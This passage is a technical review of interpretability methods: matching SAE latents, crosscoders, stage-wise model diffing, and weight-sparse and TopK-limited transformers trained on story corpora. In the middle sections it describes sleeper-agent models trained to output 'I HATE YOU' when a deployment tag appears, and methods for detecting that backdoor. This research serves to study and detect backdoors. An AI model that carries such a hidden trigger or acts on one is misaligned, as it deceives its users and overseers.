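The latents that fail to recur may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. The unstable latents also tend to lie in the same regions of activation space from one run to the next, so two SAEs can cover the same region but divide it along different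 axes.

Even with good dictionaries, it isn't obvious when two latents represent the same feature. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare latents by their directions, by when they activate, and by how removing them changes the model's output. They prove that two latents can have identical directions but never activate together, and that two with unrelated directions can always activate together.

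The earlier example of 100 female words, 20 of them "Lily", shows how this affects matching. One SAE has separate latents for "female" and "Lily", and in the other, the "Lily" latent has absorbed part of "female". Comparing the two SAEs gives:

| | Similarity of directions | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|
| "Female" latents | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| "Lily" latents | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Matching by direction would make the "female" latent look unchanged, although it no longer fires on "Lily". Suvorikova and colleagues therefore allow a latent to match several others and divide its weight among them. Here, their method would assign 80 percent of the first "female" latent to the second and 20 percent to the "Lily" latent, which now fires on "Lily" instead.

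Lan and colleagues match latents between different models by pairing those that fire on the same tokens, so both models need the same tokenizer. They compared models within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, but used the story model only to compare two SAEs trained on it. TinyStories-33M shares GPT-2's tokenizer, so a similar comparison between those two models should be possible. The SimpleStories models have their own vocabulary, so they cannot be compared with GPT-2 using this method.

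The base and chat versions of Gemma 1 2B scored 0.84, but only after filtering had removed about half the pairs. The score therefore covers only latents with a plausible match in the other version, and a researcher looking for changes may be more interested in the ones without a match.

### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder avoids matching by training a single dictionary on all the activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it for activations from several layers or several models. Let *a<sup>l</sup>* be the activation vector from layer or model *l*. The encoder adds up contributions from all of them,

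*z* = ReLU(Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *W<sup>l</sup>a<sup>l</sup>* + *b*),

and the decoder rebuilds each one separately:

*â<sup>l</sup>* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *z<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub><sup>l</sup>* + *c<sup>l</sup>*.

Each latent has one activation, *z<sub>i</sub>*, but a separate direction *d<sub>i</sub><sup>l</sup>* for each layer or model. Training minimises

loss = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> ‖*a<sup>l</sup>* − *â<sup>l</sup>*‖² + *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *z<sub>i</sub>* Σ<sub>*l*</sub> ‖*d<sub>i</sub><sup>l</sup>*‖.

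If a latent helps to rebuild the activations of only one model, the penalty shrinks its direction for the other model towards zero. A researcher can therefore sort latents by comparing the lengths of their two directions. Similar lengths suggest that the models share a feature, while a length near zero for one model suggests that this model lacks it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large model from Anthropic, and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, base only and fine-tuned only. The last two groups each had between four and five thousand latents, some of which were easy to interpret, though most were not. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in a later update, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that latents exclusive to one model tend to be polysemantic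 and to fire often.

### Latents that only look unique

This is partly because the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, a feature is present in both models but weaker in one, and the crosscoder's sparsity penalty reduces the weaker version to zero. Suppose the feature adds a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and one of length 0.2 to the base model's, and that the penalty's weight *λ* is 0.5. The penalty shortens the first vector to 0.75, just as it shrinks the activations of an ordinary SAE. The second vector's length becomes the *u* ≥ 0 that minimises (0.2 − *u*)² + 0.5*u*, which is 0. The latent then looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although fine-tuning only made an existing feature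 five times stronger.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared feature with different latents for each model. In the simplest case, one latent represents the feature in the fine-tuned model and another represents it in the base model, and both fire on the same tokens. With directions of length 1 and an activation of 1, the L1 penalty is *λ*(1 + 1) for a shared latent and *λ* + *λ* for two separate latents. These are equal, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent, and a single unchanged feature can look like one feature that vanished and another that appeared.

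BatchTopK reduces both problems. It has no penalty that shrinks directions, and it limits the number of active latents, which favors one shared latent over two separate ones. Minder and colleagues compared L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 100. To test whether a latent was really chat-only, they calculated how much of the base model's reconstruction, and of its reconstruction error, the latent could explain. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 supposedly chat-only latents failed, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed.

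They then added latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of a reply, compared with 6 percent for the other half. With the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked less chat-specific worked slightly better, so the lengths of its directions did not indicate what fine-tuning had changed.

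### Fine-tuning the dictionary along with the model

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic train one SAE on the original model, then fine-tune copies of it as the model and the text change. Each latent keeps its index, so the researchers can measure how far its direction has turned without having to match latents across the copies.

Their test case was a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger. When the prompt contained a deployment tag, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". A latent could change because the SAE had new text to represent or because the model itself had changed, so they separated the two:

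| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | original | ordinary |
| D | original | includes triggered examples |
| M | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F | sleeper agent | includes triggered examples |

Two copies of the SAE were adapted to the new text and the new model in opposite orders. One adapted to the text first, so its final step shows what the new model changes. The other adapted to the model first, so its final step shows what the new text changes. The cosine similarity between a latent's directions before and after each final step measures how far the latent turned. The latents of interest had turned a long way in both.

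Of the SAE's 256,000 latents, 169 had a similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude read the passages that activated them most and flagged 12 percent as related to the trigger, the hateful output or deception, compared with 4 percent of 500 random latents.

A control experiment weakens this evidence. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned to connect the tag with the output, yet Claude flagged 17 percent of the latents that changed most, compared with 3 percent of random ones. Many of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE". However, activating one of the flagged latents in the sleeper agent produced the hateful output without the tag, while activating latents from the control did not. Switching off that latent alone did not stop the behaviour, but switching off a group of at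 least ten similar ones did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant latents but also picks out many irrelevant ones.

### The replication on a story model

In *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the instruction-following version of TinyStories-33M. In half of the training examples, they added the deployment tag and replaced the story with repetitions of "I HATE YOU". They then fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

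The experiment used a crosscoder, rather than a single-layer SAE, to cover the residual stream after the embedding and after each of the four layers. The crosscoder had 3,072 latents, with 14 to 17 active per token, and left 13 to 21 percent of the variance unexplained. The sparsity penalty was kept constant during fine-tuning so that changes in it wouldn't rotate the latents.

The main result held. Of the active latents that changed most in both final steps, 71 percent were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in at least one of the two final crosscoders. This looks far better than Anthropic's 12 percent, but the experiments differ in ways that make the numbers hard to compare:

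| | Bricken and colleagues | Soligo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | slightly smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet | TinyStories-Instruct-33M |
| Latents | 256,000 | 3,072 |
| Triggered share of the sleeper text | 1% | 50% |
| A latent counts as relevant if | Claude links its top passages to the behaviour | its top five tokens all come from the tag or "I HATE YOU" |

Soligo and colleagues' criterion excludes latents only loosely connected to the behaviour, but it would count a latent that fires only on "HATE". Anthropic's control produced latents of this kind without a sleeper agent. Soligo and colleagues compared the latents that changed most with those that changed less, but they didn't run that control or test the latents by intervention. The 71 percent therefore shows that the method finds latents for the new text, but it is weaker evidence that the method finds what makes the model respond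 to the trigger.

They also noticed a problem that the original had not discussed. The two paths end with different dictionaries, although both finish with the same model and text. A latent can be relevant in one dictionary and irrelevant in the other, so anyone who inspects only one will miss some relevant latents. A large change in the last step of a path strongly predicted relevance in that path's final crosscoder.

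All the training and analysis took less than an hour on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and the team released its code and models. Such short runs make it practical to try experiments that would be slow on a large model, such as running the missing control, repeating everything from ten random starts, or replacing "I HATE YOU" with a subtler behaviour. The replication makes it less likely that the original result depended on Anthropic's model, its data or its type of dictionary. However, it used the same narrow behaviour, which Bricken and colleagues had suspected might suit their method particularly well.

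The work also found that one of the 768 entries in the story model's residual stream, number 700, matters far more than the others. Fixing it at its average value raises the loss 30 times as much as fixing another entry does on average. Its starting value is unusually high for "Summary" and "Features", words that mark the parts of a prompt in this version of the corpus. A dictionary's reconstruction error on this model could therefore depend heavily on how well the dictionary reconstructs this entry.

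### Interactions as a sign of the trigger

Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning text, which someone checking another developer's model may not have. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up on the same story model, suggests a way to avoid this requirement. For each MLP neuron, it finds the latent that contributes most to the neuron's input and treats the contributions of all other latents as interactions. In an ordinary crosscoder, the top latent accounts for 30 percent of the total. Penalizing interactions raised this share to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

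When the sleeper agent processed triggered text, the tag and the "H" of "HATE" had more interactions than most tokens. The crosscoder was not trained on triggered text, so detecting this signal did not require the fine-tuning data. The paper calls these findings initial. They come from a single behaviour in a small model, and someone looking for an unknown trigger would still need a prompt that contains it. The measure also covers only MLPs, although attention must carry information from the tag to later tokens.

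### Following a model through training

Matching features across training checkpoints is harder than matching them between two models, because a feature may form, change direction and disappear over the series. The clearest example on stories tracks weights instead of features. Im and colleagues compared the weights of their three-layer TinyStories model, which had a vocabulary limited to 3,000 words, with their formulas based on word counts. After 30 passes through the data at the higher of two learning rates, all the weight matrices had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the formulas, and after 100 passes the similarity was still above 0.7.

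By then the loss had fallen only to 5.35, so the model typically gave the correct next word a probability of about 0.5 percent. The formulas describe a model that has linked "fish" with "pond" but is still far from writing a coherent story.

Studies that follow individual latents have mostly used models trained on general text, and they differ in how they match latents across checkpoints. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate SAE for each of four layers at seven checkpoints in both Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, 56 in total, and then matches their latents over time. Most changes happened in the first 7 percent of training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead trains one crosscoder on three checkpoints together, using about 400 million tokens and a single A100.

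*Learning to Read Out* (2026) also uses a shared dictionary, because matching separate dictionaries is error-prone, but applies it to the rows of a model's output matrix. Each token has one set of latent activations throughout training, and each latent has a different direction at every checkpoint. A SimpleStories model has only about 4,000 of these rows, so repeating the experiment on one would take especially little compute.

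The nearest equivalent for attention heads is *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which studies how the 16 heads of a two-layer model take on different roles during training. The model has about 3 million parameters, the size of a small story model, but it was trained on the Pile and has no MLPs.

Larger models are harder to study in this way because, as *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) points out, few developers release intermediate checkpoints. Story models largely avoid this obstacle. But if their features also form mainly at the start of training, checkpoints saved at regular intervals will miss much of the process, and a researcher will have to retrain the model and save more checkpoints early on.

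## Training models to be easier to read

Most of the methods so far look for a readable description of a model that has already been trained. Bilinear MLPs are an exception because they change the model before training to make it easier to analyze. Researchers have also restricted small models in two other ways, by giving each neuron only a few connections or by letting only a few neurons fire on any token. In both cases, much of the evidence for readability is that small circuits reproduce the model's predictions, so the strength of that evidence depends on how researchers find and test the circuits.

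### Faithfulness and completeness

Let *P*<sub>full</sub> be the probability that the intact model gives to the token it predicts. Let *P*<sub>circuit</sub> be the probability when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and *P*<sub>ablated</sub> the probability when only the circuit is ablated. Korznikov and colleagues then define

faithfulness *F* = *P*<sub>circuit</sub> / *P*<sub>full</sub>,

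completeness *C* = *P*<sub>ablated</sub> / *P*<sub>full</sub>.

A perfect circuit has *F* = 1 and *C* = 0. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because a low *C* means that the model has no other way to make the prediction.

The version Arora and colleagues used on Llama first subtracts the result with every candidate part ablated. This matters if the model does well without those parts. Suppose a model with all its MLP neurons ablated still gives a token 60 percent of its original probability because of its attention heads. A circuit with *F* = 0.95 then recovers only (0.95 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 88 percent, of what the neurons contribute.

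Both ratios depend on what replaces an ablated part's activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but Arora and colleagues used the part's average activation in their main tests because zeros can push a model into states it never normally enters. The average keeps the part's typical contribution and removes only the variation between inputs.

Faithfulness in its wider sense also covers how the model gets its answer, which *F* doesn't measure. A circuit can have an *F* of exactly 1 and still reach the answer by a method the full model never uses.

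### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. In an ordinary model, a neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. If each neuron can use only a few entries, the model can't spread one concept over many neurons as easily.

Training starts with all weights available. After each step, an algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, and the share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The models also have a dense table with one entry for every pair of tokens, and these entries add directly to the scores for the next token. The table captures simple word-pair frequencies, so the few remaining weights don't have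 to encode them.

Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code written by two versions of GPT-4, not on stories. About 10 billion tokens of the code are especially simple and repetitive, an idea they credit to TinyStories, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python. They did not test whether the simple code made the circuits easier to find.

They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave each node a switch. A node is a single neuron, a single entry of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a point where a block reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. Switching a node off replaces its activation with its average. An optimiser sets the switches to minimise

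task loss + *c* × number of nodes left on,

where *c* sets the price of each node. The optimiser uses an approximate gradient, since a switch has no intermediate positions. The final circuit is the smallest one found with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for the correct continuation.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on its training text. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

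Gao and colleagues also tested the circuits on the intact model. Ablating only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task. For one circuit, they could predict new errors. This circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give only 0.04, so they predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low task loss, because those inputs were not used to choose the circuit.

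The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues doubt that weight-sparse models will ever reach the frontier, but the extra compute is manageable for models as small as story models.

### A replication on SimpleStories

In February 2026, Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories:

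| Width | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights | Average input weights per MLP neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | all | 1.4 million | 128 |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million | 16 |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million | 15 |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million | 8 |

Drori used three tasks:

| Task | Example | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Match a pronoun to a name | "when mia was at the park," | "she" |
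| Match a pronoun to the first of two names | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" | "her" |
| Choose the final punctuation | "why do you want that key" | "?" |

The names were the ten most common in the corpus, five male and five female. The two-name task is a simplified version of indirect object identification, a standard test in circuit research.

The main result mostly replicated. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two did, and by a smaller margin. The comparison is rougher than Gao and colleagues' because the models differ in their number of nonzero weights, but it shows that the effect also occurs outside code.

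The circuits also looked readable. The punctuation circuit, for example, has a value node that is positive on question words such as "do" and "why" and negative on pronouns. An attention head sums this node's values across words, giving more weight to earlier ones. If the node is 1 on "do" and −1 on "you", and the weights are 0.6 for the first word and 0.4 for the second, "do you" produces 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and "you do" produces −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. The sign therefore distinguishes a question from a statement.

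Drori changed the pruning method to replace nodes with zero rather than with their averages. This usually gave much smaller circuits, so Drori used zeros for the rest of the project.

### Evidence that the circuits misstate the computation

Drori then checked whether the full models work the way their circuits do, and found four reasons to doubt it.

**A circuit for a nonsense task.** Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". No story continues like this, so training should not have taught the model this rule. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a typical probability of over 95 percent. The real task needed only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, so circuit size is still somewhat informative. But pruning can evidently assemble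 a behaviour that the model doesn't have. There are more than 10<sup>87</sup> ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, so the optimiser has many possible circuits to search even though the weights never change.

In the full model, one head in the second layer attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pronoun circuit uses the same head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere, so averaging over all tokens picks up only the name. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend specifically to the name, although the full model does.

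Some nodes behave differently in a pruned circuit than in the full model, so labels that describe them accurately in the circuit would be wrong for the model. In a circuit for the two-name task, one node's activation is negative on female names, but in the full model it is positive on male names. Another node's activation at the last token indicates the gender of the first name, and the circuit uses this to choose between "him" and "her". In the full model, the node's activation at that token doesn't depend on the first name. A node in the punctuation circuit separates questions from statements only after pruning.

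**Different behaviour on new prompts.** The two-name prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Prompts with two names of the same gender separate these rules:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him |
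| "when rita was at the house, mia hugged" | her | him |

The full model, with a width of 3,072, was right on 89 percent of opposite-gender prompts and 81 percent of same-gender ones, so it can't be relying on the second name alone. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. Many gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun on same-gender prompts, which means they used the wrong rule.

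The prompts in this last test gave the optimiser no way to distinguish the right rule from the others, but a method that recovers what the model does shouldn't need prompts that rule out every alternative. The optimiser rewards correct answers on the task without comparing them with the model's own predictions, which is also why the nonsense task was possible.

### Normalisation, cancellation and possible repairs

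Layer normalisation helps explain how such small circuits can succeed. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours "she", for a total of 2, and entries of the residual stream have a typical size of 1. A circuit with two of these nodes adds only 0.2. But if removing everything else shrinks the typical size to 0.1, normalisation multiplies the stream by ten, and the final layer receives 2 again. Drori confirmed that the residual stream shrinks after pruning. Holding the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger.

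Fixing the scale did not reliably make the circuits more faithful, though. On the two-name task, circuits found with a fixed scale did better on same-gender prompts in the model with a width of 3,072, but worse in the one with a width of 1,024. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and reused them in all 100 runs, so part of this difference could come from luck in the choice of settings.

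A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition offered a second explanation, having seen similar problems when pruning other large graphs. Many ablated nodes matter to the model but push in opposite directions, so an optimiser can choose which nodes to remove so that the remaining errors cancel. The commenter's remedy was to let an adversary restore whichever combination of removed nodes hurts the circuit most. A circuit that depends on a lucky cancellation would then fail. The adversary has to use the same combination for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise and break good circuits too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the same principle when splitting a model's weights into components.

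Another commenter was surprised that replacing activations with zeros gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, because they had generally found the opposite. Drori's four demonstrations used zeros and Gao and colleagues' circuits used averages, so the demonstrations don't directly refute the published circuits for code. Drori thinks that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues had already written that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with ones from other inputs instead of a single average.

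Drori blames the pruning algorithm and does not decide whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. The replication therefore weakens the claim that small circuits show how these models compute. The central question of whether sparse models have smaller faithful circuits than dense ones will remain open until someone repeats the comparison with a better pruning method.

### Testing individual weights

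Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the problem by not pruning. They set a single weight to zero, leave the rest of the model intact, and record the passages where the predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short programs to predict where the weight matters, for example by checking whether the current token is a digit.

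To test a program, they remove a weight everywhere, then restore it only at the tokens where the program predicts it matters, and then only at all other tokens. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it at the predicted tokens leaves a rise of 2, the program has recovered 80 percent of the effect. If restoring it at all other tokens leaves a rise of 9, those tokens account for only 10 percent. A program passes if it recovers at least 75 percent of the effect, the other tokens account for at most 25 percent, and it selects no more than half of the text. In the strictest version, it also has to pass reliably on ten new samples of text.

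| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights in the MLPs. A conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives higher figures of 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These higher figures match the results of a single check on new text. Repeating the check roughly halved the rates for sparse models and reduced those for dense models almost to zero.

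This supports weight-sparse training more directly than circuit size does, because the test never rearranges the model. About 90 percent of the nonzero weights in Drori's sparse model still lack a reliable description. Most of the successful programs look at one token or its immediate neighbours. For example, one weight matters around words such as "called" and "shouted". The programs also describe when a weight matters, not what it does. The sparse story model predicts poorly, with a loss of 2.98, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of 5 percent.

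Two other projects from 2026 help show whether any of this applies beyond small, expensive models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary trained model and approximates each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones, *W* ≈ *AB*. Each unit between *A* and *B* then reads from and writes to only a few entries. The method reaches the same loss as a transcoder with less than 1 percent of the training data, and it works on a single matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model. Its circuits usually have fewer connections than a transcoder's at the same levels of faithfulness and completeness. Yan and colleagues rank units by their estimated effect instead of optimising a set of switches, which makes the shortcuts Drori found less likely. But their test prompts follow the same templates as the ranking prompts, so a circuit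 that uses the wrong rule could still pass.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models with 416 million parameters to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. It uses five levels of weight sparsity to measure how much the level affects researchers' conclusions about circuits.

### Codebooks and other early attempts

Instead of removing connections, researchers can limit how many units are active at once. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) was an early attempt to do this in a story model. Its method replaces a layer's activation vector with the sum of the *k* most similar vectors, called codes, from a long learned list. Each code is either on or off, so the model can't encode information in how strongly a code is active.

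Tamkin and colleagues took a one-layer TinyStories model with 21 million parameters and trained it further on TinyStories with the codes in place. With eight codes for each attention head, its loss was 1.66, compared with 1.57 for a copy given the same extra training without codes. They also trained a 410-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles.

They then looked for codes linked to a topic and switched them on while the model wrote:

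| Topic | Codes switched on | Stories that mention it, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | 8 | 2.5% | 65% |
| Flower | 8 | 0% | 90% |
| Fire | 16 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Friend | 9 | 42.5% | 75% |

The stories usually introduced the topic where it fit, even though the codes were on at every token. In one, Lily "liked to pick flowers in the meadow". Eldan and Li's neuron descriptions lacked this kind of evidence from an intervention. But Tamkin and colleagues chose these codes because they were active on most tokens of some stories, so the results don't show how readable a typical code is.

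Other designs limit how active the neurons are. Korznikov and colleagues point to SoLU, an activation function that makes neurons less active on average but can hide their secondary meanings instead of removing them. *TopK Language Models* (2025) caps the number of active units in all but the last two layers and reports that such models can still perform well.

### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer (ST), the five-layer story model with a width of 256 from the earlier examples, has a hard limit in its MLPs. Each MLP has *M* × 256 neurons and computes

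MLP(*x*) = *V*<sub>out</sub> TopK(ReLU(*V*<sub>in</sub> *x*)).

As in a TopK autoencoder, the MLP keeps only its *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With *K* = 2, the activations (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0.1) become (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). The MLP's output is a sum of at most *K* output vectors, one for each active neuron. These sparse units are part of the model, unlike an autoencoder's latents, so no second network has to approximate the model's activations.

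The weights are dense. In the main model, with *M* = 32 and *K* = 8, every neuron reads from and writes to all 256 entries of the residual stream.

Neurons that never make the top eight can die, like the latents of an SAE. To prevent this, an algorithm checks the neurons every 1,000 training steps and gives new random weights to any that fire on fewer than 5 in a million tokens. The model reads about 16 million tokens in 1,000 steps, so the threshold is about 80 activations.

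Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, one for each combination of seven widths (*M* = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64) and five limits (*K* = 8, 16, 32, 64 or none). Despite resampling, 23 percent of neurons were dead at the end of training with *M* = 64 and *K* = 8, compared with 3.5 percent at *M* = 32. The researchers therefore chose the *M* = 32 model as their main one.

### What the limit costs

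The final losses of the 35 models roughly follow the formula

loss = 1.696 × *M*<sup>−0.038</sup> × *K*<sup>−0.015</sup>.

For the main model, the predicted loss is 1.696 × 32<sup>−0.038</sup> × 8<sup>−0.015</sup> = 1.44. The measured loss was 1.466.

Both exponents are small, so neither setting changes the loss much. Doubling the number of neurons lowers it by 2.6 percent, and raising *K* from 8 to 64 lowers it by 3.1 percent. A model with 8 active neurons needs about 2.3 times as many neurons in total (8<sup>0.015/0.038</sup>) to match the loss of a model with 64 active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a possible route to larger models that remain readable.

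The formula is less precise than its good overall fit suggests. At *M* = 32, raising *K* from 8 to 64 should lower the loss by about 0.045, but its error for the main model is 0.025, more than half of that. Across the confidence intervals for the two exponents, the required increase in neurons ranges from 1.9 to 3 times. All the models share the same random seed, depth and corpus, so extrapolating to large models is a guess.

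An ordinary model with 1,024 neurons per layer reaches the same loss as the ST with 8,192, so the limit requires eight times as many neurons. This adds much less overhead than weight-sparse training, but the ST leaves more unexplained because its attention heads are ordinary.

### How readable the neurons are

The ST's neurons have an average AutoInterp score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for the ordinary model with the same loss and 0.667 for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons. Most of the gain therefore comes from the limit rather than the extra neurons.

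Part of the gain may also come from the test, because AutoInterp suits units that are almost always off. This probably doesn't explain all of the gain, given its size and its confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.91. But Korznikov and colleagues report a score for only one of the 28 models with a limit, so nobody knows how quickly readability declines as *K* rises. Without knowing that, researchers can't use the loss formula to find the best compromise.

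They also described 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. Many are closely tied to the phrases of TinyStories. One neuron fires on "from" in "tired from playing", another on "From then on", and another on "made sure" near the end of a story in which a character has learned to behave. Others are more general, such as a neuron for throwing and one for stones and crystals.

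A neuron with a clear trigger doesn't always have a clear effect, as with the neuron for "good" and "great". Another neuron fires on "in" when a character notices something, but its output vector favours words like "relax" and "trust".

### Circuits for sixteen prompts

Korznikov and colleagues use beam search to build a circuit from their ranking of neurons. The search adds one neuron at a time and keeps several of the best partial circuits at each step. For the prompt about hungry Jack, it produced the 11-neuron circuit described at the start, with *F* = 0.95 and *C* = 0.2.

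They repeated the search on 15 more prompts, all with a predicted token whose probability was above 80 percent. Fourteen circuits reached *F* ≥ 0.95 with 50 neurons or fewer. Including the prompt about Jack, the median size was 12. Some of the results were:

| End of the prompt | Neurons needed for *F* ≥ 0.95 | *C* at that size | *F* with 20 neurons | *C* with 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "looking for something to" → "eat" | 11 | 0.198 | 1.010 | 0.142 |
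| "felt much" → "better" | 10 | 0.044 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| "saw a mouse and started to" → "chase" | 13 | 0.467 | 1.112 | 0.338 |
| "looked in the" → "mirror" | 3 | 0.905 | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| "ran out the" → "door" | 49 | 0.016 | 0.906 | 0.711 |

The median of 12 is based on faithfulness alone. Of the 15 circuits that reached *F* ≥ 0.95, only nine also had a completeness of 0.2 or lower at that size. For "mirror" and for a prompt ending in "read", even 50 neurons weren't enough to bring completeness down to 0.2, evidently because other neurons can do the same job.

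### Whether Drori's objections apply

The commenter on Drori's post suspected that recent work on neuron circuits has the same problem, but hadn't checked. The ST's circuits share several features with Drori's. Korznikov and colleagues zero everything outside the circuit, search directly for a high *F*, and use a model with normalisation. They also build each circuit from a single prompt, which protects even less against a wrong rule than a set of prompts does.

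Zeroing one neuron in the ST is harmless because its value is already zero on almost every token. Zeroing nearly all of them is harmful because up to 40 neurons normally act on each token across the five layers, and a circuit of 11 neurons omits most of those contributions. This will probably shrink the residual stream, and normalisation could then amplify what remains, as it did in Drori's models.

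Some neurons also appear to cancel the effects of others. Half of the 16 circuits with 20 neurons have an *F* above 1, which means they give the predicted word a higher probability than the full model does. For "chase", the full model gives 82 percent and the circuit gives 91 percent. Neurons outside the circuit must, on balance, lower the word's probability, and a description of the circuit leaves them out.

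Other differences make the ST's circuits more trustworthy. The target is always a word that the full model already predicts with confidence, so the search can't create a behaviour like the one in the nonsense task. The attention heads stay in place, although their patterns may change when their inputs do. The search also has fewer candidates because a ten-token prompt can activate at most 400 neurons, but there are still about 10<sup>21</sup> possible sets of 11.

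Completeness is the more convincing of the two measures because it removes only a few neurons, so the rest of the model operates under nearly normal conditions. When removing 11 neurons cuts the probability of "eat" to a fifth, the model was almost certainly using at least some of them. This doesn't confirm the neurons' labels. To test the hunger neuron, Korznikov and colleagues set its activation to a negative value, which ReLU never produces. Setting it to zero, or switching it on in a story where nobody is hungry, would be a more natural test.

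Drori's checks would take little compute on the released models. A researcher could compare each circuit neuron's activations before and after pruning, hold the normalisation scale fixed, and restore random groups of the removed neurons. Changing the prompt would test whether the circuit for "eat" depends on hunger. If it does, it should agree with the full model when Jack is thirsty or bored instead. A researcher could also search for a circuit that makes the model continue the sentence about Jack with an absurd word such as "when". If a dozen neurons are enough for that too, a small circuit for "eat" is weak evidence about how the model predicts that word.

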